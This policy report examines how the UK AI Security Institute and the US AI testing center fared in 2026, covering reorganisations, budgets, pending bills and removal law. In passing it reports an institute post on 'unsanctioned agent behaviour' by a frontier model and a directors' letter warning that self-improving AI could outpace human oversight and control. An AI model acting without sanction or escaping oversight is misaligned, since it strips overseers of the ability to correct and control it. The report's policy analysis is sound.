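Ian Hogarth's warning bore more directly on the institute's prospects because he was its chair. According to the business magazine Raconteur, he said that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Many of the institute's specialists could earn far more in industry, so even a few months of uncertainty might lead some to leave, and the institute would struggle to replace them.

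Raconteur also cites an Institute for Government estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, and far more in lost productivity. Dunlop writes that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Both are general figures, not estimates for this break-up. The £15 million estimate fits the break-up poorly because Burnham mostly enlarged existing departments. The institute probably accounted for little of the cost, since it moved as a single team.

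The delays are better documented. The press had already published a list of which teams were going where, but in early August Onwurah complained that ministers had still not confirmed it. She saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but feared that important issues would get lower priority (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

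Tim Flagg, head of the trade association UKAI, was more hopeful. Before the announcement, he suggested that a reorganisation might put AI "at the very heart of the Cabinet Office", and the institute did move there. But being in the Cabinet Office does not guarantee influence. Ball credits the Government Digital Service's early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments, while Dunlop says the service struggled to achieve digital transformation from there. Both may be right, because the Cabinet Office's power helps a small team only when senior people use it for that team.

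### Leadership and publication after the move

Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director earlier in the year. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and by November he and Nate Burnikell were both directors. The new directors may have started before Burnham took office, so their arrival is weak evidence about the effects of the move.

The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that Leung would take that post and also become security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She was giving up two full-time jobs, as the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, because of personal circumstances. The institute kept her advice but lost an unusually direct link to the prime minister. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

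The institute also kept publishing. By September it had posted about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In October it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate advanced models, according to Daws (2026) in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The post is better evidence of independence than the guidance, because the institute publicly reported bad behaviour by a model whose developer could refuse it access to the next one.

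### The November letter

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Downing Street published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), and the institute also posted it, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The directors told Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

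According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do. They planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' internal estimates.

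Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November while arguing for an international agreement on AI. The institute clearly had his attention, but its warning supported a policy he was promoting that same day. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how he would treat an unwelcome finding, such as evidence that his own departments were using an unsafe model.

### Access still depended on others

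The move gave the institute no authority over developers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

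Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. By October the institute was again receiving major American models before release, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

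Sean Cairncross, who runs the office that reportedly made this request, also reportedly took part in stopping the US center's publications in June. If both reports are accurate, the same White House office limited the testing bodies of two countries within a few months. It kept the US center's findings from the public and kept models from the UK institute's testers. This is close to a common-cause failure, and Burnham's support for the institute could not prevent it.

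### Complaints from Parliament

MPs found it harder than the prime minister did to get the institute's attention. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in a letter on 7 September. He said in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and had received no confirmation until that week. The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The delay overlapped with the reorganisation, which may help explain it, though Byrne gave no cause.

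That month, according to Mint, de Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, while stressing that it still tested other leading models before release. Such letters are useful to MPs, but the institute has no statutory duty to report to them.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The Commons business committee then called for a separate regulator with legal powers (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

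### The British and American outcomes compared

Until 2026 the UK institute and the US center had similar histories, including a change of governing party and a new name with a stronger security focus. In 2026 the UK institute gained standing with the prime minister and kept publishing, while the US center stopped publishing most of its assessments.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the UK institute and the US center is that the two leaderships wanted different things. Burnham could use a respected public adviser in his argument for international rules, while the White House wanted security agencies to lead and kept its testing framework private. Legal form can't explain the difference, because neither office had a statute. Closeness to the head of government doesn't explain it either, because Burnham brought the institute to the centre of government in July and the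 US center's officials were reportedly answering to the White House by November.

This suggests that an office with no statute can do well as long as powerful people value its work. Neither country had a statutory testing body to compare with these two, so we cannot tell from them whether political support matters more than law, or how much legal protection would have helped. A legal duty to publish might have prevented the American halt, or officials might have avoided that duty by classifying the results.

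Other differences between the countries could account for much of the contrast. The UK institute was larger and better funded. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government can influence them through export controls and its security agencies. Britain has fewer ways to find out what an unreleased model can do, so its ministers would lose more by weakening their testers. The institute was also well regarded before Burnham took office. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

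Burnham's support is also recent. He told MPs in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office, and a prime minister who became interested that fast could lose interest when another crisis comes. British departments can also be short-lived. The science department lasted just over three years, and an earlier department for innovation and universities about two, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*. The institute may well have to move again, and unless Parliament legislates first, the next prime minister will be as free as Burnham was to decide where it goes and whether it continues.

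## How annual budgets expose a small oversight body

The US center has had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, plus a one-time loan. Nobody has publicly proposed ending its funding, and the president has asked Congress for more than twice as much in the latest budget. But the center's money comes one year at a time and often late. Congress, the White House budget office, the Commerce Department and NIST can each reduce or delay it, sometimes because of disputes unrelated to AI.

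### Three years at $10 million

The center started on money left over in the Commerce Department's budget, which Reich (2025) calls "couch change" in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, was about its fifth hire. He says one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him.

Reich also says that Congress never funded the institute. FedScoop reported in 2024 that Congress had given NIST up to $10 million to establish it, the same year NIST's total budget fell by nearly 12 per cent. Both accounts may be roughly right, since NIST had to find the money within a shrinking budget.

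The table shows what followed. Fiscal 2026, for example, began in October 2025.

| Fiscal year | Regular money | How it came | Loan money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Congress set a ceiling | About $5.7 million (by subtraction) |
| 2025 | $10 million | NIST drew on its general research funds | $4.3 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress set a ceiling, almost four months late | None |
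| 2027 | Undecided; the president asked for $27 million | Stopgap until 11 December 2026 | None planned |

The amount stayed the same in fiscal 2025, but the center depended more on NIST's managers. Congress passed a continuing resolution for the whole year, and *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) shows that NIST planned to take $10 million for AI from its general research funds. The managers could probably have chosen a smaller sum.

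### From the president's request to the committees

NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. Either the department or OMB can cut the center's request before Congress sees it. For fiscal 2027, both approved a large increase. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the center's base as $11 million and requests another $16 million and 34 new posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million rather than $27 million, apparently because it includes a general adjustment for inflation.

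The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by nearly 14 per cent, to $729.2 million, so the center would grow while the agency around it shrank. For example, the center tests models for biological dangers, but NIST's biotechnology programme would lose 35 per cent of its funding and might lose staff whom the center could consult.

Congress can ignore the president's figures. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, but MeriTalk reported that a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million instead. NIST's laboratories received $843.9 million, compared with the $707.2 million requested, according to the March 2026 update by Gates and Szakal.

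The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, 29.6 per cent less than in 2026. Much of that drop is money for local projects that members of Congress had added the year before. Funding for the laboratories would fall 14 per cent, to slightly below the president's request, so any increase for the center would have to come out of other NIST research.

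The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research in AI, quantum science and weather across three agencies, including NIST, but this general support doesn't commit any particular sum to the center.

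Small differences in a budget's wording can matter more than its totals. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 law, which gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and, within that, "up to" $10 million for the center. Because this wording set no minimum for the center, NIST could have given it $2 million and still complied. Agencies usually follow the intent of these statements, however, because the same committees decide their funding the next year.

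In an April 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST's AI work. They did not ask them to turn the center's funding ceiling into a minimum (ARI, 2026).

### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Under a continuing resolution, an agency usually can't start new work or spend faster than it did the year before. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies. The White House asked for several in late 2026, including money for missile defence, submarines and fighting wildfires, but press accounts of its list do not mention the center.

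As of 6 December 2026, Congress had not extended the government's funding beyond 11 December, according to KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). Trump signed the current stopgap on 2 September. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that Congress had finished none of its 12 yearly spending bills by the end of November. The House had passed three and the Senate none.

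Another stopgap seemed likely. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* describes negotiations over a three-month extension into late March, and identifies the war in Iran as the main obstacle. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that the White House suggested 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a betting market put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

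Under an extension to 31 March, the center would still be funded at a rate of $11 million a year for half the fiscal year. It would receive $5.5 million over those six months, instead of the $13.5 million it would have received under the president's request. Congress could provide the full increase in April, but the center would then have only six months left in the year to hire people and sign contracts.

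A shutdown is more disruptive, because employees who depend on the lapsed money generally have to stop work. The government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and NIST was among the agencies without a full-year budget. The effect on the center is unclear, and NIST's budget updates of March and June 2026 don't discuss it. NIST's research account had $81 million left over from the previous year, so the center may have been able to keep some people working.

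The late budget affected the center for longer than the shutdown did. On 23 January 2026, Trump signed the law funding NIST for fiscal 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House had passed it by 397 votes to 28, so serious opposition in that chamber can't have caused the delay. The law protected NIST when funding for other agencies lapsed later in 2026. In December the center had no such protection, because Congress had not passed the center's fiscal 2027 funding.

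### After Congress has voted

Even after the president signs the funding law, NIST has to wait for its money. According to Szakal, NIST must first draft a spending plan, which Commerce and OMB review and Congress then approves. In June 2025, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, NIST could still give only an estimated date for Congress's approval. Its March and June 2026 timelines both showed the executive branch reviewing that year's plan. If the June timeline was up to date, that review was still under way five months after the law was signed.

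These reviews let officials delay an office's work without announcing a cut. A president can also withhold money more openly under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, by proposing to cancel funds and holding them back for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If the proposal comes late in the fiscal year, the money may expire before Congress acts. Trump tried this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen.

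That tactic would work less well against the center because NIST can carry research money into the next year. There is no public sign that the administration has withheld the center's funds for political reasons, and a slow review is the more realistic danger.

By its own figures, NIST had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and committed only $38.2 million, leaving a quarter uncommitted. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just the center. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, and it filled the equivalent of 67 of 81 full-time AI jobs. The staff losses and late funding may explain most of the gap. NIST then planned to catch up by committing about $70 million in 2026.

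### The loan

In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2024) announced that the institute would receive $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' technology projects. Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of Congress, called it a one-time grant and argued that AI safety needed steady appropriations. But the fund expects agencies to repay at least some of its money. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists the full $10 million as transferred and repayment at 20 per cent.

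The fund's rules suggest that NIST owes more. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, in February 2024, five months before the loan began, GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new investments. If that rule applied, and the 20 per cent refers to the whole loan, NIST has returned $2 million and owes at least another $3 million. If the center had to repay that over three years, it would lose $1 million a year, a tenth of its regular budget.

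Transformer estimated the center's resources for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million by adding half of the loan to the $10 million from Congress, so the end of the loan would cut them by a third. Based on official records, the loss would probably be somewhat smaller, at about a quarter. NIST lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in 2025 and none in 2026, so the cash had probably all arrived by September 2025. By about April 2026 the center had committed $6.2 million of the loan, or roughly $3.6 million a year. When the rest runs out, its yearly resources would fall from about $13.6 million to $10 million.

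This cut happens automatically when the loan runs out, unless Congress or NIST replaces the money. Another loan would be harder to get, because the fund made this one with money from a one-time pandemic relief law. Both chambers now propose only $5 million a year for the whole fund, and since May 2025 it has favoured projects that can repay the full amount.

A flat budget loses a little buying power to inflation each year. At 3 per cent inflation, $10 million buys after two years what $9.43 million bought at the start ($10 million divided by 1.03 twice), a loss of about 6 per cent. The lost $570,000 would cover the pay and benefits of two or three senior AI researchers at the salaries in NIST's 2027 budget request.

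### How much more the UK institute has

Published comparisons put the UK institute's funding at about six, eight or ten times the US center's. Much of the difference comes from how people count the US money. Transformer estimates the US center's funding at $15 million and the ratio at almost six to one, which implies a UK budget of just under $90 million a year. Dividing that by NIST's $11 million base gives a ratio of about eight. Excluding both the loan and the extra $1 million raises it to about nine.

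The tenfold figure comes from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Young, 2026). It may be nine rounded up. But the group also said the UK institute had ten times the staff, which is hard to believe. Transformer put the difference at a little over three to one. The group was supporting a bill to strengthen the US center, so it had a reason to choose the most striking comparison.

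The £360 million that The New York Times reported for the UK institute must be a total for several years. At $90 million a year, or roughly £68 million at about $1.33 to the pound, it would last a little over five years.

If the $15 million estimate is right, the UK institute has nearly twice as much money per employee as the US center. Some of the UK institute's money pays for research done elsewhere, including part of the £27 million Alignment Project. The US center could not copy that programme without giving up most of its own work.

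British budgets are also more predictable. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, and the June 2025 spending review fixed day-to-day spending until March 2029. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can rely on winning, and Britain has no equivalent of an American shutdown.

The Treasury's settlement gives the institute less certainty than it may seem to, because it was made with the science department, which Burnham broke up about a year later. Ministers had to move the institute's money to the Cabinet Office, and they can still shift funds between programmes. The institute has some protection from delays in the legislature but much less from the government changing its mind.

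### Hiring, contracts and long projects

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted talented people to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government, although they could easily earn more in industry. A one-year budget makes this recruitment harder, because someone leaving an AI company for two years will want to know that the job will still exist in the second year.

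NIST's pay doesn't make up for the uncertainty of annual funding. In its request, NIST budgets about $169,000 a year for a senior AI researcher, while the UK institute can pay up to £145,000, or roughly $190,000. NIST also expects recruitment to be slow, so it counts the 34 new posts as only 25 full-time jobs in the first year, assuming they will be vacant for a quarter of the time. If the money arrives six months late, the center may get very little work from the new staff before the year ends.

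A late budget may disrupt contracts more than salaries. Pay and benefits account for only about a third of the $16 million increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and outside services. Agencies generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet provided. Under stopgap funding, the center could buy computing for a few months, but it could not safely promise a supplier a two-year contract. Suppliers often charge more for short contracts, so a late budget may also raise the center's computing costs.

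Research that takes several years is exposed to all of this. The DualChem chemistry test was released about 20 months after the announcement of the center's agreement with Scale AI, a period that touched three fiscal years and included the 2025 shutdown. Scale's involvement may have helped, since a private company doesn't have to stop work when Congress misses a funding deadline.

NIST's request sets a target of eight published evaluations of leading AI models in 2027 and twelve in 2029 if it gets the extra money. Without the increase, the 2027 target is four. More money won't help the center reach either target if the White House keeps its halt on most publications.

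### Is annual control a form of accountability?

There is a reasonable case for making the center ask for money every year, because elected representatives should be able to reconsider what a public body does, especially one without a statute. The Iran negotiations show how strong this power is, since Democrats were using the December deadline to seek limits on a war that the president supports. Annual votes also allowed Congress to reject the large cuts that Trump proposed for NIST in fiscal 2026.

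Yearly budgets also let lawmakers correct a figure that was too low. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill to put the center into law, wants about $100 million a year for it. But he acknowledged in June that nobody could yet know how much it needs, according to Roll Call. If Congress had set a five-year budget for the center in 2024, its funding would have been certain until 2028, but at $10 million a year.

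This argument justifies an annual vote held on time, but not a vote four months late or a slow review by officials after Congress has decided. If a dispute over Iran causes funding to lapse, the center may stop work even though nobody in Congress has judged its performance. Congress also needs to know what it is paying for, and the halt on publications makes that harder to find out. The target for published evaluations at least gives appropriators a number to ask about.

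Congress could make the center's funding more dependable while still voting on it every year. It already approves some spending a year in advance, including most health care for veterans, so those services can continue when the next budget is late. More simply, it could replace "up to" with "no less than" in the center's budget line, the wording it already uses for NIST's AI research as a whole. Officials could still delay the money, but NIST could no longer quietly spend most of it on something else.

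## What a statute can and cannot protect

No law requires the US center to exist or sets its duties. A statute could take some decisions about the center away from the executive. Congress can list the center's duties, protect its leaders from dismissal, give it funding that lasts longer than a year, or require it to publish its findings and report to legislators. These measures protect against different threats, and the 2026 bills contained only some of them.

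### Three bills for one center

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, got furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, Roll Call reported. Its details come from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a rewritten text dated 22 June. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, has four sponsors, two from each party. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the most ambitious text.

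| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Introduced, February 2026 | Draft, June 2026; later split into separate bills |
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Head | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | NIST's director is responsible | Director chosen by the commerce secretary |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No sum in the center's section | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
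| Power over developers | None | No new enforcement power | Licenses auditors, receives incident reports, refers cases to the Attorney General |
| Publication | Evaluations optional | Combined, anonymised information optional | Must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Yearly report to Congress | From the commerce secretary | From NIST's director, on an advisory consortium | From the center's director |
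| Expiry | After five years | None in the center's section | After three years |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills the science committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte thought he could combine them into one bill in time for a December vote. When Congress's term ends on 3 January, any bills it has not passed lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

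The next Congress will be more interested in AI laws, but a strong bill could still fail. Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A modest bill for a voluntary testing center therefore has better odds than one that restrains developers.

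### Listing the center's duties

Writing duties into law mainly protects a center from being abolished. All three texts order officials to set one up within 60 or 90 days. A president who then wanted to close it would need a new act of Congress, at least until the section expired.

A list of duties also makes it harder to change the center's mandate quietly, but it locks in whichever mandate the drafters preferred. H.R. 9363 concentrates on national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which is close to the center's mission since 2025. S. 3952 and the Great American AI Act draft would add methods for detecting and labelling synthetic content, a subject from the Biden years. Someone who thinks the center lost something important in 2025 might oppose H.R. 9363 as written.

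Even a binding list leaves officials a lot of room. H.R. 9363 requires the director to evaluate "covered" AI systems from American and adversary developers, but NIST's head and the director would define "covered", in coordination with the White House science office and security agencies, and they could define it narrowly. If they neglected the duty altogether, it is hard to see who could sue them, because plaintiffs in US federal courts have to show a concrete injury. Congress would have to press them through hearings and budgets.

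H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft also contain a clause to prevent the center from being sidelined, as happened in 2026. The clause would require any White House interagency process on AI policy to include the center's director, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Officials could easily evade it by settling a matter by telephone before the formal meeting, but the director would still have legal grounds to complain.

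S. 3952 has an unusual provision that would let only the company and the center see a company's confidential material. Read literally, it would stop the center from passing such material to the White House or the NSA. Developers might share more as a result, but the center would find it harder to run joint tests with agencies that know about weapons.

The texts also differ on where to put the center. S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 keep it in NIST, although H.R. 9363 lets the commerce secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. The Great American AI Act draft formally establishes it "within the Department of Commerce", in the words of Rep. Trahan's office. A center outside NIST would have one less layer of management between it and the secretary. It would also no longer be part of a scientific agency with its own publication rules, which may matter more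 if the main worry is political interference.

### Money and staff

H.R. 9363 only authorizes $20 million a year for the center, so Congress could still provide the money late or provide less. The Great American AI Act draft would protect the center's funding better. Any money Congress appropriated would stay available until spent. The director could also charge fees to licensed auditors and to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and spend those fees without waiting for an appropriation.

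Fees would protect the center fairly well from stopgap funding and shutdowns. They would also tie its income to the industry it oversees, but this is less worrying because companies couldn't cancel a legally required fee as they could a contract. The weak point is that, under the draft, the director "may" charge fees but doesn't have to, and can do so only after a formal rulemaking, so a director who wanted a smaller center could leave the fund empty.

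The bills' expiry dates limit the protection they offer. If Congress had passed the Great American AI Act draft in December 2026, its section on the center would expire in December 2029, during the next president's first year. H.R. 9363 would last until December 2031, about two months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money. The executive could keep the center running after either date, as it does now, but would no longer have to.

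The provision that would help with staff losses is special hiring authority. H.R. 9363 would let the secretary pay up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service scales, up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap, then withdrew it. The cap applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also includes the power to hire ordinary employees, so a strict reader could take 15 as the limit for the whole staff. That would be about half the center's likely size in 2026, and surely isn't what the sponsors meant.

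### Duties to publish and report

A duty to publish is the obvious answer to the halt on the center's assessments in June 2026. H.R. 9363 contains no such duty for evaluations, which the director "may" make public "as the Director determines appropriate". An earlier version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) of 16 June, at least required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute text dropped that requirement six days later.

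H.R. 9363 gives the director, not the White House, the decision on evaluations, and it sends publications through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories. A brave director could use both provisions to resist an instruction to stay quiet. But the commerce secretary appoints the director, and the bill does not stop the secretary from appointing a new one.

Developer confidentiality also limits publication. Under H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft, the center could not release information a company had supplied unless the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. One practical reason is that testing is voluntary and companies might otherwise share less. A stronger duty to publish would need to define which results belong to the center and which belong to the developer.

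The Great American AI Act draft partly avoids the problem by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, with each day counted separately. No White House official could stop these reports by instructing a civil servant. The US Attorney General, who serves the president, could still decline to enforce the requirement, but the draft also lets participating state attorneys general sue.

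Reports to the legislature address slower kinds of damage, such as unfilled jobs and abandoned projects. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report on the center's budget, goals, measures of success and gaps in staff. If that had been law in 2025, Congress would probably know how many people left the center that year. The commerce secretary, who might be responsible for the gaps, would submit the report, whereas under the draft Great American AI Act the director would write it. Neither proposal would require the report to state how many evaluations the center completed and how many it withheld. Adding those numbers would let Congress notice a halt on publication without relying on leaks.

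### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, American lawmakers who wanted an independent agency gave it a board, fixed terms and limits on dismissal. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The law allowed the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these.

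On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court held that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of these as executive power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions.

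Fixed terms and balanced boards are much weaker without protection from dismissal. A seven-year term now mostly sets the date by which a commissioner must leave, and a president can remove the members who belong to the other party. A term still has some value because the official does not automatically leave when the government changes, so a president who wants them gone must dismiss them openly.

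The ruling left several exceptions and open questions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), agencies that belong to Congress may also fall outside the rule, and the Court did not decide whether the rule covers certain specialised courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies another open question, the status of "inferior officers", officials whom a department head typically appoints and supervises. Earlier rulings let Congress protect some of them if they had limited duties and made no policy, and *Slaughter* neither confirmed nor rejected this.

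The open questions matter for the center because its director would probably count as an inferior officer at most, and H.R. 9363 denies the director any power to regulate. The Court also did not reject the idea that a body with "no part of the executive power" might be exempt from the general rule. Congress therefore has a better chance of shielding from the president the head of an office that only tests and reports than the head of a regulator that can block a model.

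Nobody has tested this argument in court, and it could fail because signing agreements with companies and spending public money might count as executive power. None of the three bills gives the director a term or limits dismissal, so a removal like Collin Burns's would be as lawful under them as it was in April 2026.

The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress can make interference harder. It can require the Senate to confirm the head of an office, so that a president who dismisses one needs the Senate's approval for a replacement. It can require a minimum number of board members before an agency acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Court has also never questioned general procedural rules, which could include a duty to give written reasons before withdrawing an evaluation. The drawback is delay. A president could leave a board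 without enough members to act by dismissing some of them, and an office that tests models a few weeks before release can't wait long for a vote.

### One regulator in the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, that would go far beyond a voluntary center. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model's release. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the center limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

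If one office held this authority, companies would know whom to deal with, and the same people could test a model and act on the result. But after *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the head of such a regulator at will. A president who opposed AI rules could then stop licensing, testing and enforcement by appointing one official. Today, that appointment affects only a voluntary testing programme.

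The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also shows how little legal protection an important office can get. It would have given most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill created this official in one line of its definitions. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not have needed Senate confirmation, and the bill provided no money or hiring authority. The office would have had 180 days to write rules for frontier developers and their auditors. The bill did not mention the existing center.

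The sponsors may have fixed some of this since. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Bodies that already had a statute

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has most of the legal protections the center's supporters want. Congress created it in 2018, listed its duties in law and required Senate confirmation for its director. It still lost about a third of its staff in 2025 through buyouts, dismissals and transfers. The administration proposed cutting almost $500 million and more than 1,000 posts in its fiscal 2026 budget request. CISA has had no confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump nominated Sean Plankey that March, but senators held up the vote, partly over disputes unrelated to cybersecurity.

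CISA's statute protected its existence and may have helped it get a formal role in the June 2026 testing order, but it didn't protect CISA's size or leadership. The confirmation requirement helped keep the director's job empty, even though it should make a director harder to replace.

The Office of Technology Assessment had different protections. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. Because the office belonged to Congress, no president could dismiss its director, and this kind of body might still be exempt after *Slaughter*. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and the next year ended the office's funding, which was about $22 million annually. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money.

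These two cases suggest that codification may not be enough. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding because its statute left that decision to Congress, and an appropriation would have saved it. CISA had appropriations but still lost staff, because its statute did not protect its staffing from a president who wanted to cut it.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to undermine because it imposes duties directly on companies and many authorities share its enforcement. Its main rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

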